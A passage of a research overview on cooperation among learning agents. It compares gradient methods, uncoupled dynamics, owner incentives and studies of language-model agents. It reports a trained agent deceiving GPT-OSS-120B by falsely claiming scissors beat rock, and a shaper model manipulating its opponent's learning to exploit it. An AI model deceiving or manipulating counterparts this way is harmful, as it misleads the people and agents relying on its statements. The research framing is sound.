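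## Can independently owned agents and language models use these methods?

In each experiment so far, one research team controlled all the agents and could read their parameters, gradients and rewards. Companies that deploy competing agents would share much less of this information, and each would want to know what it gains from using an update that helps the group.

### What each update has to know

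| Method | What an agent needs from the others while it learns | Can separate owners run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient learning | Nothing beyond what it observes in play | Yes |
| SGA | Their gradients, and the cross-derivatives that link each player's gradient to the others' parameters | Only if they exchange parameters and derivatives |
| AgA | Their rewards, and second derivatives of the group loss across everyone's parameters | Hardly, because it needs centralized training |
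| FCGrad | Their rewards | Yes, if they report rewards honestly |
| LOLA | Their parameters, payoffs and learning rule | Only with estimates or assumptions in place of the real values |
| Advantage Alignment | Their advantages | Yes, if learning ends before deployment |
| DUOS | Only their actions, once its rule is trained | Yes |

SGA's correction for player i is (λ/2) Σ (Jⱼᵢᵀ − Jᵢⱼ) ξⱼ. Player i can compute Jᵢⱼ from its own loss if it knows player j's parameters, but Jⱼᵢ and ξⱼ are derivatives of player j's loss. Owner j could keep that loss secret and send only the product Jⱼᵢᵀξⱼ, but would need player i's parameters to compute it.

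An agent using AgA can estimate its own part of the group gradient from shared rewards. However, its part of Hcξc also contains the other agents' group gradients, and the sign rule sums dot products over all agents' parameters. FCGrad requires neither the other agents' gradients nor these sums. In the version that Kim and Sycara tested, each agent uses only its own observations and the shared rewards to train two networks, one to predict its own return and one to predict the average return.

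LOLA can use estimates for some of the information it needs. The LOLA entrant in the DUOS tournament inferred its opponent's strategy from the opponent's actions, but it still used both payoff tables and assumed that the opponent was a plain gradient learner. DUOS also needs private information, but only in advance, when Lee and colleagues train the rule and score it with exact values computed from both players' strategies.

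### Learning rules that ignore the others' payoffs

If owners keep their payoffs secret, their agents have to use uncoupled learning rules, in which a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoff functions. Plain gradient learning is uncoupled, while SGA, AgA, FCGrad and LOLA are not. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled dynamics can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a unique equilibrium.

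A variant of matching pennies shows why hidden payoffs put a learner at a disadvantage. In the standard game, player 1 gets 1 point if the coins match, and player 2 gets 1 point if they differ. If player 2 instead gets 3 points for showing tails against heads, player 1 has to show heads a quarter of the time instead of half to keep player 2 indifferent between heads and tails. Player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so an uncoupled player 1 can learn this only from player 2's behavior.

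Besides secrecy, the theorem assumes that learning rules have no memory beyond the current strategy, as Toonsi and Shamma (2026) point out in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. They call rules with extra memory higher-order. Earlier work had already used one such rule, which is uncoupled and anticipates changes in payoffs, to reach the equilibrium of Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample.

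In the game with losses xy and −xy, for example, each player can keep a running average of its own gradient and follow twice its current gradient minus that average. If the average catches up at a rate of 1 and the steps are tiny, the players spiral into the origin, whereas plain gradient learners circle it forever. Neither player needs to know anything about the other's loss, so in this game owners can get the stability that SGA provides without sharing derivatives.

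Toonsi and Shamma prove much more generally that in any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player randomizes over all its actions, some higher-order uncoupled rule converges to that equilibrium when play starts nearby. The equilibrium must meet a regularity condition, which nearly all games satisfy. They extend the result to players who observe only the payoffs they receive. But they also show that no rule works for every game, by constructing pairs of games in which any rule that learns the randomized equilibrium of one cannot learn that of the other. An owner may therefore need to know a good deal about the game before choosing a rule.

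Random experimentation is another way around the original theorem. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that if the one-shot game has a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomizes, players who experiment and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach one.

These theorems are about reaching equilibria, which need not be cooperative. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, mutual defection, so a procedure that succeeds by Hart and Mas-Colell's standard ends in mutual defection. The running-average rule also fails to produce cooperation in the public goods game. Each player's slope is always 0.25, so the average approaches that value and the players stop contributing, as plain gradient learners do.

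Ignoring other people's payoffs makes one kind of cooperation impossible. In the public goods game, a plain gradient learner behaves the same whether its partner's contributions help or harm it. An uncoupled partner, which ignores the learner's payoffs, therefore cannot learn to contribute only when this helps the learner, just as SGA could not distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the version in which mutual defection is better.

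A partner that responds to how it is treated reveals more information. If player 2 rewards contributions, player 1 can learn without seeing player 2's payoffs that contributing raises its own payoff. DUOS relies on this kind of evidence when it cooperates with its own copies.

### Would a self-interested owner adopt the update?

Letcher and colleagues say that SGA does not guarantee that players act in their own interest, and the game with losses xy and −xy gave an example. An owner might still want SGA in that game, even though some individual steps go against the owner's interest. If player 1 uses SGA and player 2 uses plain gradient learning, both with tiny steps, the players spiral into the origin. Since y changes at the rate x, player 1's loss xy adds up over time to the change in ½y². y ends at zero, so player 1's total loss is −½y₀², where y₀ is the starting value of y. That is a gain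 unless y₀ is zero. Two plain learners would instead circle the origin, and their losses would cancel over each lap.

It is harder to persuade owners to adopt updates that serve the group. In the next example, player 1 follows the group gradient in the public goods game and player 2 is a plain gradient learner. Both start by contributing half their budgets, and α = 0.1.

| Steps | Player 1 contributes | Player 2 contributes | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Social welfare |
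|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.69 | 2.63 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

Welfare ends where it began, but player 1 has in effect given half a point to player 2. If player 1's owner switched to plain gradient learning, both players would end with 1, which is 0.25 more than player 1 gets now. If player 2's owner switched to the group gradient, both would end with 1.5, which is 0.25 less than the 1.75 player 2 gets now. Each owner therefore gains 0.25 by choosing plain gradient learning, whatever the other owner does. This makes the choice of learning rule a social dilemma too, with the same payoffs as the original choice between contributing and keeping the money.

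FCGrad limits the damage to a lone cooperator but does not prevent it. In this game its two gradients are exactly opposed, so a lone FCGrad agent never moves from 0.5. Once player 2 stops contributing, the FCGrad agent earns 0.875 and player 2 earns 1.375. Kim and Sycara's fairness result assumes that every agent uses the method.

Sharing rewards also gives owners a reason to lie about them. Suppose a favour lowers player 1's reward by 0.25 and raises player 2's by only 0.1. A player 1 that maximises the total reward would correctly refuse. But if player 2's owner triples the rewards it reports, the benefit appears to be 0.3 and player 1 does the favour.

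### One developer or several

A single developer who trains all the agents avoids most of these difficulties. Kim and Sycara give the example of traffic control, where each intersection's controller might reduce its own congestion in ways that make traffic worse across the network. A city that runs every controller can read all the parameters, has no reason to falsify rewards, and presumably cares about total traffic. It can train on the group objective directly, or use FCGrad if it also cares about which neighbourhoods have the longest waits. Incentives become a problem again if these agents later meet outsiders, because they may never have learned when to stop cooperating.

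Rival developers need a method that benefits whoever adopts it. They can also train their agents in private. A developer can simulate both sides of a game, where it knows all the payoffs and advantages, and then release an agent that acts only on what it observes. Advantage Alignment and DUOS both allow this, but the simulated rivals have to resemble the real ones. An Advantage Alignment agent that keeps learning after its release would also need the real rivals' advantages.

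### Steering a language model that is still learning

Companies already deploy language models as agents that may meet each other, which brings these questions closer to practice. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one model can steer another's learning. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. They trained the models with PPO, adjusting small add-on matrices (adapters) instead of all the weights.

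Each prompt described the game and its payoffs and gave the outcome of the last round, and the model answered with a single token such as "C" or "D". The ordinary learner updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after 100 rounds, by which time its opponent had updated five times. The shaper's prompt also gave the number of times each outcome had occurred over that period. The shaper could therefore learn which behaviour changed the opponent to its advantage, without second derivatives or access to the opponent's parameters.

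In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received a reward of 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator 0. The table shows average rewards per round after training.

| Repeated game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
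| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the plain prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated less, then held its cooperation steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew it. The opponent ended with far less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting, much like the plain learner that faced DUOS. The two agents scored 4.06 in total, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

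Extra information alone does not produce the effect. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner counts of earlier outcomes within each 20-round episode, both players still defected. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. But the study used one small model, and the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game. It therefore shows that such steering is possible, but not how easy it would be against an unfamiliar agent.

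The Stag Hunt result is encouraging for cooperation between rivals. Two ordinary learners settled on the worse equilibrium in 90 per cent of runs, but a purely self-interested shaper led its partner to the better one in every run.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma required a hand-designed reward. The researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its other payoffs unchanged. They also considered paying the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, but found that this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. With summed payoffs, the shaper gets 4 by cooperating with a defector and 2 by defecting, so it has no reason to punish defection. The bonus preserves that reason, because the shaper still gets 0 by cooperating with a defector and 1 by defecting.

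### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned language models with Advantage Alignment. They first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent rewarded for its own score, on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. All of them became greedy in all three test games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this training made the models less cooperative than they had been at the start.

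In Trust-and-Split, the most demanding game, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then simultaneously claim a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. If both players claim everything, each gets five coins, for an average of 27.5 points per player. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, the average is 50.

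The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways and paired the resulting agents. Each entry below is the average score of the agent in the left column.

| Own agent trained on | Against individual rewards | Against summed rewards | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed rewards | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

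Agents trained on summed rewards did almost perfectly with each other but terribly against greedy agents, just as the lone cooperator did badly in the public goods game. No self-interested owner would choose them, because whichever type of rival they face, another type of agent would score higher.

An owner who uses Advantage Alignment instead of training on individual rewards scores 1.3 points less against a greedy rival, but 11.6 points more against a rival that also uses Advantage Alignment. If all rivals are of these two types, an owner does better on average with Advantage Alignment once about 10 per cent of them use it. With Advantage Alignment, owners therefore face something like a Stag Hunt, in which joint adoption is an equilibrium, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

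That calculation probably makes the method look better than it is. The 41.6 comes from agents playing copies of themselves, whereas rival companies would train their agents separately, and those agents might learn different habits. Scores also varied a lot between training runs, and the agents became greedy in 2 of the 8 runs with Advantage Alignment. When the researchers applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

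A further test supports the idea that cooperation is the best reply to these agents. Piche and colleagues froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. The new agent learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, learned to exploit it. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B dates from 2025 and ran with little reasoning, so newer models may be harder to fool.

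Without the Advantage Alignment term in training, every run produced a greedy agent, even when the agent also practised against its own earlier versions. In a version of the splitting game without messages, the agent also needed that practice, and the average score fell from 111 to 83 without it. Instructing an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games.

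### Cooperation by working out who the other player is

Another approach omits the shaping term. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models. Like language models, these predict the next item in a series, but they handle only moves and rewards. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Half of its opponents were other learning agents and half were random memory-one strategies that never learned, and the agent wasn't told which kind it was facing.

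Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, using ordinary reinforcement learning on their own rewards. Two controls ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only against another learner. In the other, they trained against the full mix of opponents but were told at the start whom they were playing.

Weis and colleagues explain this in stages, and tested each one:

- An agent trained only against the random strategies learned to identify its opponent during play and switch to the best response.
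- When the researchers froze that agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent exploited its habit of adapting, and coaxed it into cooperating while keeping the larger share.
- When two such exploiters then trained against each other, each one's pressure on the other to cooperate made both more cooperative.

This approach requires less of independent owners than the earlier ones, since an agent needs only its own history and rewards. But the second stage shows that if an owner trains an agent to adapt and then stops its learning, others who keep training their agents can train them to exploit it.

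These results seem to conflict with those of Piche and colleagues, whose agents also practised against varied opponents but became greedy without the shaping term. However, the opponents varied in different ways. Earlier versions of one agent may all behave similarly, while random memory-one strategies include unconditional cooperators, defectors and many kinds of reciprocator. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because they adapt within a conversation and train on diverse behaviour. Nobody has yet shown this with the training they describe, and random opponents are harder to generate for a negotiation than for a game with two moves.

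### SGA and AgA on language models

No published study appears to have applied SGA or AgA to language models. The most similar method applied to them is a version of the extra-gradient method. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) uses it to train language models on human preferences that can be circular, where people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A. No answer is then best, so the method looks for the equilibrium of a game in which two players each try to give the answer people prefer.

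Zhou and colleagues prove that their method converges to the equilibrium at a geometric rate if the game includes a penalty for straying too far from a reference model. In their experiments, it also beat the baselines with the same amount of training. SGA was designed for this kind of problem, but the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating.

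Noise is probably a bigger obstacle than computation to using SGA and AgA in games between language models, even with an estimator such as DiCE. An agent that negotiates in writing makes a choice with every token, and a second derivative estimated from sampled play has to account for all of those choices. Computation is more manageable because Jacobian-vector products avoid the large matrices and adapters reduce the number of trained parameters. Companies using SGA with each other would also have to exchange model parameters, which most would refuse to do.

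A single developer could probably overcome these obstacles in a small game with one-token answers, like those of Garcia Segura and colleagues. SGA would probably add little there, given its results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. AgA would be more interesting to test, because Li and colleagues designed it to raise the group's return while taking individual interests into account. Agents trained with AgA would have to outscore agents trained on summed rewards, which already come within a fraction of a point of the maximum when they play each other in Trust-and-Split. They would also have to do reasonably well against greedy agents, which nothing in the AgA update is designed to ensure.
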